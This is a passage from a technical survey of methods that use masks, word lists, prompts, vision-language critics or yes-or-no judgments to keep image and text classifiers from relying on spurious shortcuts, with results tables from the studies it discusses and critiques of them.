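When a shortcut can appear anywhere in an image, the rule has to locate it. Rieger and colleagues wrote such a rule for the coloured patches in skin-lesion photographs, which appear beside about half of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones. The SLIC algorithm divides each photograph into segments of neighbouring pixels with similar colours, and a patch usually forms its own segment. The program then averages the colour of each segment and marks those that differ substantially from typical white skin. With 19,372 benign images, drawing a box by hand around one patch in each affected image would take about 19 hours at four clicks per box.

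The table shows results on test images without patches, averaged over three runs.

| Training | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Labels only, leaving out training images with patches | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| RRR with the generated masks | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| CDEP with the generated masks | 0.89 | 0.61 |

Leaving out the images with patches achieved more than half of CDEP's gain in F1. This only requires knowing whether each image contains a patch, so a rule that detects patches without locating them precisely would be enough.

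RRR did much worse than no penalty, but memory limits forced Rieger and colleagues to use small batches and a low learning rate, and they could not tune RRR widely. CDEP's gain is also hard to interpret. CDEP improved accuracy even with misplaced masks in tests by Friedrich and colleagues, and Rieger and colleagues did not run that control. Their test set also contains no image in which a patch points to the wrong diagnosis, because no malignant image has a patch.

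The rule depends on skin colour. On a photograph of dark skin, it could mark healthy skin as a patch, and if the threshold is too low, it could mark a dark lesion too. The penalty would then discourage the model from using the lesion. The rule could also miss a patch close to the colour of white skin.

A rule also covers only the shortcuts that someone listed. Doctors often place a ruler beside a lesion they suspect is cancer, and Rieger and colleagues found rulers in 13% of malignant and 5% of benign images in a rough count. At those rates, about 23% of the photographs with a ruler show a malignant lesion, compared with 10.5% of all photographs. The networks learned to use the ruler whether or not CDEP had penalised the patches.

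Some shortcuts have no separate location to mark. Rieger and colleagues coloured handwritten digits so that each digit had its own colour in training, then inverted the colours in the test. A digit's colour and shape share the same pixels, so no mask can help. CDEP can instead apply the rule that no pixel should matter on its own, which still lets the network use combinations of pixels. This raised test accuracy from 0.2% to 31.0%, while RRR left it at 0.2%. Random guessing would give 10%, so CDEP did better than chance, but the network still misclassified most digits.

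### Learning to find an artefact from examples

A ruler varies too much in position, colour and angle for a simple colour rule, but a few dozen examples may be enough to teach a program to find it. Pahde and colleagues take an approach of this kind in *Reveal to Revise*. One basic version has three steps:

1. A person tags some images that contain the ruler and some that don't, without marking where it is.
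2. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets, using the features from a late layer of the network. Its weights form a direction v in the space of features.
3. At each cell of the layer's grid, the program computes the product v · h, where h is the cell's feature vector. Cells with high values probably contain the ruler, and a threshold turns them into the irrelevance mask A.

Tagging takes little time. By the rough count above, about 5.8% of the skin photographs contain a ruler, so finding 50 of them means looking through about 850 images, or 14 minutes at one second per image.

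If most of the tagged rulers lie beside malignant lesions, v can also encode the appearance of malignant lesions, and the mask will cover real evidence. Tagging equal numbers of benign and malignant images in each set reduces this risk. The mask also can't be finer than the layer's grid, and, as with the other rules, someone has to notice the ruler before it can be masked.

### Word lists

For text, a rule can be as simple as a list. Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, trained a network to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia. Trained on labels alone, it gave "I am gay" a toxicity probability of 0.915 and "I am straight" one of 0.085, because words for some groups often appear in abusive comments. Liu and Avci made a list S of such identity terms and added this penalty to the loss:

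$$
\lambda_1\sum_{i\in S} a_i^2
$$

Here a is the word's integrated-gradients attribution, which adds up gradients along a straight path from a neutral input to the actual input. With the penalty, the two sentences scored 0.141 and 0.144.

To measure the bias more widely, they inserted different identity terms into the same set of toxic and harmless sentence templates. The last column of the table sums the absolute differences between each term's false alarm rate and the overall rate, so zero means the rate is the same for every term.

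| Training | F1, Wikipedia comments | AUC, templates | Difference in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.728 | 0.885 | 2.77 |
| Every listed word replaced by the same token | 0.607 | 0.930 | 0.00 |
| Penalty on the listed words | 0.752 | 0.952 | 0.01 |

Replacing the words also removes the bias, but F1 drops by 12 points because the network loses information it needs. With the penalty, the network can still use the words, and F1 rises slightly. The penalty increases training time from one minute to 30, or to six with a coarser approximation of the path.

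Liu and Avci also used a list in the opposite way, to reward attribution to known toxic words. This greatly improved accuracy when they trained on only 1% or 5% of the comments. But with the smallest training sets, a program that flagged every comment containing a listed word did better than either network. The reward became less useful as the training set grew, because the network learned the toxic words from the labels.

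A word on the list can still matter in some contexts. Liu and Avci acknowledge that their classifier may miss comments that use an identity term itself as an insult. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, address this by penalising only a word's average effect over different surroundings. Let s be the model's score for hate minus its score for no hate. The importance of a word w in a text x is

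$$
\phi(w) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[s(x) - s(x\setminus w)\bigr]
$$

where x∖w is the text with w masked, and the average runs over other words that a language model might plausibly place next to w. The penalty is α times the sum of φ² over the listed words. If a word raises the score by 1 with half of its likely neighbours and lowers it by 1 with the other half, φ is zero and there is no penalty, even though the word affects every prediction.

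Making their list took little work. They trained a simple linear classifier on 24,353 posts from Gab, a social network with much hate speech, and picked 25 group names from its most heavily weighted words. Just reading all the posts would take about 51 hours if they average 30 words each. For posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, they used ten words. To measure false alarms, they tested the models on New York Times articles that contain the listed words, assuming that the articles had no hate speech.

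| Training | Gab: F1 | Gab: news accuracy | Stormfront: F1 | Stormfront: news accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 67.9 | 77.8 | 55.4 | 92.3 |
| Listed words deleted | 63.4 | 89.8 | 54.6 | 92.5 |
| Penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 83.2 | 55.6 | 93.9 |
| Penalty, α = 1 | 66.7 | 90.1 | 55.0 | 95.4 |

On Gab, the stronger penalty cut false alarms from 22% of news articles to 10%, as much as deleting the words did, and lowered F1 less. The weaker penalty raised F1 slightly but removed only about a quarter of the false alarms. A team therefore has to choose α using both F1 and the false-alarm rate, because a model that never predicts hate would score 100% on the news articles.

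The penalty also made some words that were not on the list less important. "Mosques" and "muhammad" were among the 20 most important words before the penalty and fell 260 and 635 places after it. A list therefore doesn't have to name every related word, although there is no guarantee that the penalty will affect a particular word left off the list.

A replication by Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, gave mixed results. Scores on Gab were lower than in the original experiments, but the penalty with α = 0.1 still raised F1 from 60.1 to 64.2 and news accuracy from 70.5% to 74.6%. On Stormfront, Purohit and colleagues count the claimed improvement as reproduced, but their table shows that news accuracy fell from 91.9% to 90.9% with the penalty, whereas Kennedy and colleagues had found a 3-point rise. The benefit is therefore better established on Gab than on Stormfront,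 where there were few false alarms to remove.

A list can also deal with a shortcut that is rare in the training data. Rieger and colleagues altered film reviews so that "she" appeared only in positive ones and "he" only in negative ones. The two words occurred in about 2% of the reviews. On test reviews that contained them, CDEP raised accuracy from 64.2% to 78.0%. Reviews picked at random for hand annotation would mostly have contained neither word.

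### Turning a prompt into a mask

The rules so far require someone to identify the shortcut. A written description of the task can be enough if another model can find what it describes. Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification*, propose a method called GALS that uses CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images with captions to score how well a text matches an image. GALS works as follows:

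1. A person writes one or more prompts for the whole dataset, such as "a photo of a bird" and "an image of a bird".
2. For each training image, Grad-CAM computes which regions raise CLIP's score for the match between image and prompt. This gives a map of 7 by 7 cells, which the program enlarges to the size of the image.
3. The program combines the maps from the different prompts and rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1. The result serves as a soft relevance mask M.
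4. The classifier trains on the labels and on an RRR-style penalty.

For m images in a batch, with ŷ the classifier's output, the penalty is

$$
\frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum (1-M)\left|\frac{\partial \hat y}{\partial x}\right|
$$

A pixel with M = 0.5 gets half the penalty of one with M = 0, so uncertain regions get a weaker penalty. CLIP is not needed once training ends.

On Waterbirds, Petryk and colleagues compared GALS with CLIP itself and with the Attention Branch Network, which learns its own attention map without guidance.

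| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds-100, worst group | Waterbirds-100, average over groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 73.1% | 34.3% | 69.8% |
| CLIP without further training | 43.5% | 43.5% | 73.2% |
| Attention Branch Network | 65.0% | 41.6% | 72.2% |
| GALS | 76.5% | 56.7% | 79.7% |

CLIP was poor at telling waterbirds from landbirds, but its maps improved a classifier trained on labels to make that distinction. Finding a bird is easier than identifying it, so the model that produces the masks doesn't have to be good at the final task.

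The prompt can also change which feature the classifier learns. On Waterbirds-100 relabelled by background, worst-group accuracy rose from 72.9% to 80.2% with prompts such as "a photo of a landscape".

Petryk and colleagues chose the settings by accuracy on validation images in which each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. A team that has just discovered a shortcut often has no such images, so its settings may be worse. Drawing boxes may also be nearly as quick here, since 48 boxes take less than six minutes to draw. With boxes on 48 images of Waterbirds-100, the best ordinary ResNet-50 of Rao and colleagues reached 56.1% accuracy on its worst group, about the same as GALS, although the two studies trained their networks differently.

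Prompts are more useful when nobody can say exactly what the shortcut is. Petryk and colleagues used prompts for "meat" to help a network distinguish five kinds of red meat in food photographs, which raised accuracy from 67.4% to 71.2%. In another task, the network had to classify people in photographs as men or women by appearance, and ordinary training made it rely partly on their surroundings. With prompts for "a person", accuracy rose from 66.8% to 74.2% for women but fell from 83.6% to 79.8% for men. The gap therefore narrowed partly because the network made more mistakes about men.

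GALS fails when CLIP's map highlights the wrong region. In some photographs of crowded plates or partly hidden birds, the map missed the object, and the trained classifier kept using the distracting region. In rare cases the map for one prompt was zero everywhere, which would have penalised the entire image, so Petryk and colleagues used the map from the other prompt. Prompts that describe relations, such as a person in a blue shirt next to a table, may also be too hard for CLIP. A newer model such as SAM 3 can outline what a phrase describes more precisely, but a prompt that describes the wrong thing would still produce the wrong mask.

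### Descriptions that a vision-language model applies

A prompt such as "a bird" can't express what a doctor knows about a lesion. Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues, in *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (CVPR 2026), use a large vision-language model, which can read a longer description and answer questions about an image. Their method, LVLM-VA, corrects a classifier that has already learned from labels:

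1. An expert describes each class in a sentence or two. For malignant lesions, the description mentions asymmetry, irregular borders and several colours.
2. The program selects the training images on which the classifier is most confident, because shortcuts tend to produce confident predictions.
3. It computes an attribution map for each selected image and groups the positive attribution into a few clusters by position.
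4. The vision-language model, called the Critic, sees the image, the clusters and the class description, and explains whether each cluster covers relevant features.
5. A language model, called the Judge, turns each explanation into a yes or no. The rejected clusters together form the irrelevance mask A.
6. The classifier trains further with the RRR loss, on batches of 8 images with masks and 64 without.

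The selection in step 2 saves many calls to the model. On knee X-rays where a letter L or R was the shortcut, 56% of the selected images contained a letter, compared with 25% of randomly chosen ones. Fixing the make-up of the batches in step 6 ensures the penalty acts in every update, which made 50 masks enough on Toy Color.

On Decoy MNIST, masks for 256 images brought accuracy close to that with exact masks. The medical results are less complete. In the training data, half of the healthy knee X-rays but only 2.5% of the arthritic ones had a letter, and half of the benign skin lesion photographs but only ten of the 1,800 malignant ones had a coloured bandage. Neither link held in the test sets. The table gives averages over seven runs from the supplement to the preprint *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (2025).

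| Training | Knees: average | Knees: worst group | Skin: average | Skin: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 58.8% | 3.0% | 74.0% | 23.0% |
| LVLM-VA | 59.5% | 19.1% | 74.9% | 44.6% |
| Just Train Twice | 56.9% | 4.7% | 72.4% | 31.0% |
| Equal-sized groups | 48.7% | 34.6% | 63.8% | 50.9% |

Just Train Twice gives extra weight to images that a first model gets wrong. The last method discards images until every combination of class and shortcut is equally common, so someone has to record which images contain the shortcut. It helped the worst group most but lowered average accuracy by about 10 points.

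LVLM-VA was the only method that improved the worst group without lowering average accuracy. But both tasks have two classes, so guessing would score about 50%, and worst-group accuracy on knees was only 19%. The model still misdiagnosed about four out of five arthritic knees when the image contained a letter. Average accuracy on knees was only about 59%, which suggests that the network had learned few real signs of arthritis to use instead of the letter.

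Better verdicts from the language model would not solve this. GPT-4o, the model Koebler and colleagues mainly used, got 87% of its verdicts on the knees right, and worst-group accuracy rose by 16 points. GPT-5 got all of them right, but worst-group accuracy rose by only 20 points, to about 23%. The remaining problem must lie in the clusters, the loss, its settings or the training data. Koebler and colleagues set λ₁ to 1 for both medical tasks, the lowest value in their search, so a weaker penalty might have done better. Training on hand-drawn masks for these images would have shown how much of the error came from the masks, but they did not do this.

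The 87% figure is ambiguous. The main text defines it as the share of rejected clusters that contain the shortcut, but the supplement defines it as the share of clusters with the shortcut that the model rejects. The other 13% would be wrongly penalised evidence under the first definition, and missed shortcuts, which are less harmful, under the second.

Clusters can also mix a shortcut with real evidence. When Koebler and colleagues replaced the attribution clusters with segments from SAM, some segments joined the letter to part of the knee, and the gain in worst-group accuracy fell from 16 to 11 points. For knees, the Judge is instructed to reject a mixed cluster unless it covers a large part of the relevant features. Accepting or rejecting a mixed cluster causes an error either way, but using more clusters makes mixed ones less common. Verdict accuracy rose from 68% with three clusters to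 86% with seven, then levelled off.

This takes little human effort. If each image takes 3,000 input tokens, processing 1,024 skin photographs costs about $8 at the price Koebler and colleagues give for GPT-4o, not counting the output. A person would need about two hours to draw boxes around the lesions. The descriptions may be harder to write than they look, because experts often recognise a disease from experience without being able to say how.

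The method also relies on more written guidance than the class descriptions. The Critic's prompts, given in the supplement, identify colourful patches as bandages that should not count, the letters L and R as irrelevant, and squares in the corners of digit images as decoys, so someone had already found each of these shortcuts. The skin prompts also exclude shadows and reflections, which nobody listed, because the Judge rejects every cluster that does not focus on the lesion. Rerunning the method without the sentences about bandages would measure how well it finds a shortcut from the class descriptions alone.

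## Choosing examples and asking for less than a mask

Someone who can't say in advance what the shortcut is may still recognise it when a trained model's attribution map highlights it. Several methods therefore replace drawing with an easier question, such as whether a map looks right or which of several models to keep. Judging a map takes about 4.5 seconds, compared with 7.0 seconds for a four-click box, so these methods save much time only if one answer covers many images.

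### Yes-or-no judgments that spread

Xuan, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *SLIM*, spread a small number of yes-or-no answers over a whole dataset. SLIM has no attribution penalty. It uses the answers to choose which images a new model trains on:

1. A network trains on labels alone. For each image, the program multiplies the network's late-layer features by its Grad-CAM attribution, which emphasises the features the network used. An algorithm called UMAP then places the images on a plane, so that images with similar content and similar attention lie close together.
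2. The program divides the plane into n clusters and picks the image nearest the centre of each.
3. A person looks at the attribution map of each selected image and answers whether it highlights the right region.
4. A label-spreading algorithm passes the answers on to neighbouring images, which gives every image a probability that its attention is correct.
5. The program drops images whose attention is probably wrong. In the others, the attribution separates features of the object from features of its surroundings.
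6. The program clusters objects and surroundings separately and samples a small training set that mixes them. A new network trains on this set with ordinary cross-entropy.

Step 4 spreads the labels much like a weighted average. With plain averaging, an image four times as similar to a "yes" image as to a "no" image would get a 0.8 probability of "yes". Step 5 works only if the biased network attends to the object in at least some images.

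In step 6, the number of images from object cluster i depends on how varied the cluster is. Let r be the average distance of a cluster's images from its centre, and let N be the size of the new training set. Then

$$
n_i = N\,\frac{r_i}{\sum_j r_j}
$$

If N is 400 and one of two clusters is three times as spread out as the other, it contributes 300 images and the other contributes 100, however many each contains. A similar rule divides each cluster's share among the different surroundings, so a common combination can't dominate just because it is common.

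The table compares SLIM with training on labels alone and with Sagawa and colleagues' group DRO. Group DRO focuses training on the group with the highest loss and needs a shortcut label for every training image. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair and the shortcut is gender. NICO shows objects in unusual contexts, and ImageNet-9 has nine broad classes with varied backgrounds.

| Dataset | Maps judged | Worst group: labels only | Worst group: SLIM | Worst group: group DRO | Average: labels only → SLIM |
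|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 120 (2.5%) | 62.6% | 89.1% | 89.9% | 97.3% → 91.7% |
| CelebA | 200 (0.12%) | 47.7% | 89.4% | 88.9% | 94.9% → 90.1% |
| Skin lesions | 120 (0.7%) | 56.7% | 79.1% | 66.8% | 79.0% → 88.5% |
| NICO | 40 (1.8%) | 11.9% | 78.0% | 73.3% | 70.9% → 92.1% |
| ImageNet-9 | 180 (0.4%) | 55.3% | 68.1% | not applicable | 75.6% → 74.5% |

SLIM's average accuracy falls by about 5 points on Waterbirds and CelebA and by 1 point on ImageNet-9, but rises on the other two datasets. A second version selects images from the validation set and retrains only the network's final layer. On Waterbirds, it needed only 40 judgments to reach 91.0% accuracy on the worst group.

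Accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds fell to 85.9% with 90 judgments and 78.2% with 60, while using more than 120 hardly helped. The size of the new training set mattered as much. Worst-group accuracy was 89.1% with 10% of the original images but 82.3% with 12%. Ten per cent is about 480 images, and a balanced set of that size would need 120 waterbirds on land, more than twice the 56 available. A larger set has to take a larger share of its images from the common combinations of bird and background. To find the right size, a team needs test images on which relying on the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

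SLIM therefore depends on having some images that break the shortcut. Waterbirds-100 has none, so no subset of it could be balanced, but a box still shows the model which part of the image to use.

The two main ablations vary the number of judgments and the size of the training set. Neither removes the judgments, so they don't show how much the balancing would achieve alone. Running SLIM with random answers would measure this.

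### What the answers cost

Xuan and colleagues timed crowd workers on 120 images from each of two datasets. One group judged attribution maps and another labelled the shortcut, which in Waterbirds is the background.

| Task | Waterbirds: time | Waterbirds: agreement | NICO: time | NICO: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the map | 4.5 s | 94.6% | 5.3 s | 95.1% |
| Label the shortcut | 4.9 s | 81.9% | 7.9 s | 70.1% |

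Agreement is the share of workers who gave an image's most common answer. Judging maps was at most a third faster than labelling shortcuts, but it produced much more consistent answers.

One person could judge 120 Waterbirds maps in 9 minutes. Labelling the background of all 4,795 training images for group DRO would take about 6.5 hours. Drawing the boxes for the SAM-based method of Venkataramani and colleagues would take just under two hours, and that method reached 93.0% on the worst group.

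Xuan and colleagues also compare the annotation different methods need on Waterbirds. GRADIA and CRAYON use yes-or-no judgments to correct a network's attention, and DFR retrains the final layer on balanced groups.

| Method | What the annotator supplies | Amount listed |
|---|---|---|
| RRR | mask | all training images |
| GRADIA | yes or no, and mask | all training images |
| Energy loss | box | all training images |
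| CRAYON | yes or no | all training images |
| Group DRO | shortcut label | all training images |
| DFR | shortcut label | all validation images |
| SLIM | yes or no | 2.5% of training or 3% of validation images |

The table overstates SLIM's advantage over penalties because neither RRR nor the Energy loss needs annotation on every image. Drawing boxes on 1% of Waterbirds-100 takes less time than SLIM's 120 judgments. SLIM's worst-group accuracy is the stronger argument for it, although Waterbirds is the easier dataset.

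Spreading one answer across similar images also multiplies mistakes, because each answer stands for about 40 images on Waterbirds and about 800 on CelebA. A wrong "no" discards usable images, while a wrong "yes" keeps a cluster in which the network relied on the shortcut, so it is worth having a second person check the answers for the largest clusters. Like masks, SLIM can't correct a shortcut such as colour or lighting.

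### Spreading whole maps

Crum and colleagues apply the same idea to complete maps in *Teaching AI to Teach*. They train a model on a few human maps, then use it to annotate the remaining images. This could save a lot of work on tasks like their detection of computer-generated faces, for which people drew 10,750 maps. If people drew only a tenth of those, the model would produce the other 9,700 or so.

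This is harder for the model than spreading a yes-or-no answer, because it has to predict where a person would mark an image it has never seen. If it regularly misses one kind of evidence, a penalty based on its maps will discourage the classifier from using that evidence in any image. The human maps therefore have to cover the variety of the data, and a person should check a sample of the generated maps.

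In *Learning from Exemplary Explanations*, Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee (2023) reduce the human input further, to two images with their Grad-CAM maps. They do this because detailed feedback is expensive in medicine, where it requires an expert.

Two examples can't represent much variety. In Decoy MNIST, they would show at most two of the four corners where the square can appear. The learning-theory condition given earlier for the number of annotated examples also guarantees nothing here, because with k = 2 and 95% confidence, ε exceeds 1 even if there is only one possible model. Two maps are more likely to be enough when the images are all aligned, as in frontal chest X-rays, where the heart is always in roughly the same place. Viviano and colleagues used a single circle for all their heart images, which takes even less work.

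### Whether to annotate the uncertain images

SLIM selects typical images. The older practice of active learning instead selects the examples whose labels should improve the model most, usually those on which it is least certain. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, added explanations to this process in a method called CAIPI. In each round, the program selects an example and shows a person the model's prediction with a LIME explanation of it. The person's task depends on the result:

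- If the prediction is wrong, the person supplies the correct label and doesn't comment on the explanation.
- If the prediction and the explanation are both right, there is nothing to correct.
- If the prediction is right but the explanation highlights something irrelevant, the person marks the irrelevant parts.

As in the CounterExamples method, the program then adds copies with the marked parts randomised and retrains the model. The person only has to pick out errors among the few highlighted parts, rather than provide a full mask.

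A linear classifier shows why the copies help. Let w be its weights and φ(x) the features of an example. A support vector machine, or SVM, is shaped by the training examples nearest its decision boundary, which all have the same score if they belong to the same class. If two copies x₁ and x₂ are both among them, then

$$
w\cdot\bigl(\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\bigr) = 0
$$

The copies differ only in the irrelevant part, so the classifier can't give any weight to that difference.

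CAIPI selects the example closest to the decision boundary for an SVM, or the one with a predicted probability closest to one half for logistic regression. The experiments don't show whether this beats random selection, because they compare training with and without corrections. The best result on images came without selection. On the clothing version of Decoy MNIST, adding one corrected copy of every training image raised accuracy from 48% to 82%, compared with 85% for the input-gradient penalty. Adding three or five copies gave higher accuracy than the penalty. On newsgroup posts, where CAIPI did select uncertain examples, corrections made the explanations match the relevant words more closely. In all these experiments, a program that never made a mistake acted as the annotator.

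Uncertain examples may not be the best ones to mask. In the logistic model, the RRR penalty on a shortcut of weight w is proportional to (1 − 2p)²w². The factor (1 − 2p)² falls from 0.64 at p = 0.9 to 0.01 at p = 0.55, and to zero at p = 0.5. Uncertainty sampling would therefore spend the annotator's time on the examples where the penalty is weakest. Corrected copies don't have this weakness, because they act through the cross-entropy.

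Shortcuts also tend to make a model confident, so LVLM-VA reviews the most confident predictions. This method successfully picked out knee X-rays with the misleading letter, which supports choosing confident examples to find a shortcut. However, the result doesn't measure the effect on final accuracy.

Uncertain and misclassified examples are still useful for testing because they include the exceptions a team needs. A model that relies on the background is likely to misclassify a waterbird on land or be uncertain about it. In CAIPI, however, the annotator never corrects the explanation of a wrong prediction, even though a shortcut may be easiest to see in those explanations.

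Choosing one image per cluster, as in SLIM, can catch rare shortcuts that random selection misses. If a shortcut appears in 1% of the images, a random sample of 120 has a 30% chance of missing it. Clustering finds it reliably if those images form their own cluster. A direct test would compare the worst-group accuracy of random, uncertain, confident and clustered selection with the same number of masks.

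All these methods assume that people can tell a good explanation from a bad one. Teso and Kersting tested this with 17 students, who knew the correct rule and watched a simulated system learn it over five rounds. The share who believed the system had learned the rule was 65% when its explanations came to match the rule, 12% when they never did, and 35% when there were no explanations. The students rejected bad explanations more reliably than they accepted good ones, though five rounds is little evidence for accepting any model.

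### Choosing among finished models

The find-another-explanation procedure of Ross and colleagues needs no annotation during training. It produces a series of networks that rely on different features, and an expert chooses one at the end. Let L(θ, A) be the RRR loss with irrelevance mask A, and let T(θ) be a mask of the input values with the largest gradients in a network with weights θ. The procedure starts with an empty mask A₀ and repeats two steps:

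$$
\theta_t = \arg\min_\theta L(\theta, A_t), \qquad A_{t+1} = A_t \cup T(\theta_t)
$$

Each network is therefore penalized during training for relying on any of the inputs that earlier networks relied on most. T usually marks values whose gradient is at least 67% of the largest in the same example, about 2 to 5% of the input. Computing these marks for all 60,000 digits takes about three seconds. The procedure stops when accuracy falls or the explanations no longer change.

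On Toy Color, the first network used the corners and the second used the top row. The third could use neither and did no better than guessing. On Decoy MNIST, the second network recovered baseline accuracy, so in that case replacing masks with a choice of network did not reduce accuracy. On newsgroup posts, training accuracy mostly stayed high but test accuracy was unstable, so the expert can't count on finding a better model in every series.

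To choose well, the expert must recognise genuine evidence in an attribution map, because scores alone can be misleading. On the table of flower and tumour measurements, the first network had high training accuracy because it relied on the flower columns. Later networks had lower training accuracy but did better on test data without those columns. On Toy Color, both rules fit the data perfectly, and only someone who knows the classifier's purpose can say which is right.

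It is easy to recognise a grey square in a corner, but harder to distinguish a network that detects disease in the lungs from one that detects a particular scanner's texture there, because the maps for both networks highlight the lungs. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that gradients on individual pixels can be difficult to interpret.

The expert also has to inspect every network, because the last one is not necessarily the best, as the Decoy MNIST results showed. If the first network uses both the shortcut and real evidence, training penalizes the next one for using either.

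Ross and colleagues suggest first labelling or reviewing the examples on which the networks disagree. If one network uses the shortcut and another doesn't, they disagree mainly where the shortcut points to the wrong class, so these examples can also serve as a test set.

### Adding a signal that needs no annotation

Recent methods for chest X-rays still depend on boxes drawn by radiologists, and they often improve the attribution maps more than the predictions. In *Learning from the Right Regions* (Faruqui and Dubey, 2026), training one network with such boxes raised the share of attribution inside the right area from 14.0% to 62.5%, but raised mean average precision only from 0.635 to 0.669. These results come from single runs.

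Shu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Explanation-Guided Learning for Transformer-Based Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, combine expert marks with self-supervision, a training signal computed without annotation. Their method, H-EGL, uses a vision transformer that produces a separate attention map for each of four diseases. The loss is

$$
\mathrm{CE} + \alpha L_{\mathrm{human}} + \beta\,\frac{2}{C(C-1)}\sum_{i<j}\bigl|\cos(A_i,A_j)\bigr|
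$$

Here CE is the cross-entropy, C is the number of diseases and Aᵢ is the attention map for disease i (not an irrelevance mask). L_human falls as the map overlaps more with the expert's marks. The last term is the average similarity between the maps of different diseases. If one map covers the first and second of four equal cells and another covers the second and third, their similarity is 0.5. If they don't overlap, it is zero. Minimizing this term pushes the network to use different evidence for each disease.

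The table gives averages of five runs. MCC is the Matthews correlation coefficient between predicted and true labels, multiplied by 100.

| Guidance | AUC | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1 ± 0.3 | 57.5 ± 2.3 |
| Expert marks only | 88.4 ± 0.2 | 56.3 ± 1.0 |
| Self-supervision only | 89.3 ± 1.0 | 56.5 ± 1.6 |
| Both | 89.3 ± 0.7 | 58.3 ± 2.5 |

Leaving out the expert marks did not change the AUC. MCC and F1 each fell by 1.8 points (F1 from 69.4 to 67.6), but scores vary by about that much between runs. In workshop slides, Shu and colleagues report that H-EGL detected 69.7% of cases of atelectasis (partial lung collapse), compared with 63.8% without guidance, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the expert marks.

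H-EGL did not reduce the annotation work in this experiment, because experts had marked the disease in every training image. The result suggests that many of the marks were unnecessary, but Shu and colleagues did not train with fewer of them. The training and test images also came from the same collection, so the experiment doesn't show whether self-supervision removes a shortcut.

In principle, the maps could satisfy the last term without highlighting real evidence. This could happen if each disease had its own misleading tag in a different corner and each of the four maps highlighted the tag for its disease. The term can also penalise maps that highlight real evidence, because fluid around a lung and a collapsed part of that lung can appear in the same place.

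### Labelling the shortcut instead of locating it

Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, replace the mask with a shortcut label, such as "land" or "water". Two networks train side by side, one to predict the class y and the other to predict the shortcut s. With G for each network's Grad-CAM map, the loss is

$$
\mathrm{CE}(y) + \lambda_s\,\mathrm{CE}(s) + \lambda_{\mathrm{sim}}\,S(G_y, G_s)
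$$

where S measures how similar the two maps are. If the second network recognises water by looking at the water, the last term pushes the first network's attention elsewhere. In the version that did best overall, S is minus the average absolute difference between the maps.

The method needs a shortcut label for every training image and also uses these labels to fill each batch with equal numbers of images from every group. This balancing was essential in a preliminary test on Waterbirds, where worst-group accuracy on validation images was 85.7% with balanced batches and 53.4% with random ones.

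Group DRO uses the same labels, so it is the fairest comparison. The table shows worst-group accuracy over three runs. In Coloured MNIST the shortcut is digit colour, and Spawrious contains generated pictures of dogs on backgrounds that change between training and testing.

| Dataset | Group DRO | eX2L |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 86.0% ± 1.2 | 87.5% ± 0.6 |
| Coloured MNIST | 63.8% ± 3.5 | 67.6% ± 1.4 |
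| Spawrious, easy | 90.3% ± 1.0 | 88.1% ± 1.1 |
| Spawrious, hard | 54.4% ± 1.4 | 66.3% ± 8.7 |

eX2L gave up about 2 points on the easy Spawrious task and gained 12 on the hard one, though its results there varied widely. Labels-only training used random batches in this comparison, so the results don't show how much the maps add to balancing alone.

Shortcut labels take considerable time if people have to supply them. Labeling every Waterbirds background takes 6.5 hours, compared with about 9 hours for drawing a box on every bird, and workers agreed less often on the background labels than on judgments of maps. The method makes more sense when the labels already exist, as when a file records which hospital took an X-ray.

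Even then, the training data must include exceptions to the shortcut. If every waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land, both networks learn to predict the same thing, and the loss is just as low when the class network uses the water and the other network uses the bird. The shortcut must also be in a different part of the image from the evidence for the class. A network that recognises the hospital from the texture of the lungs would push the disease classifier away from the lungs, where the evidence for pneumonia is.
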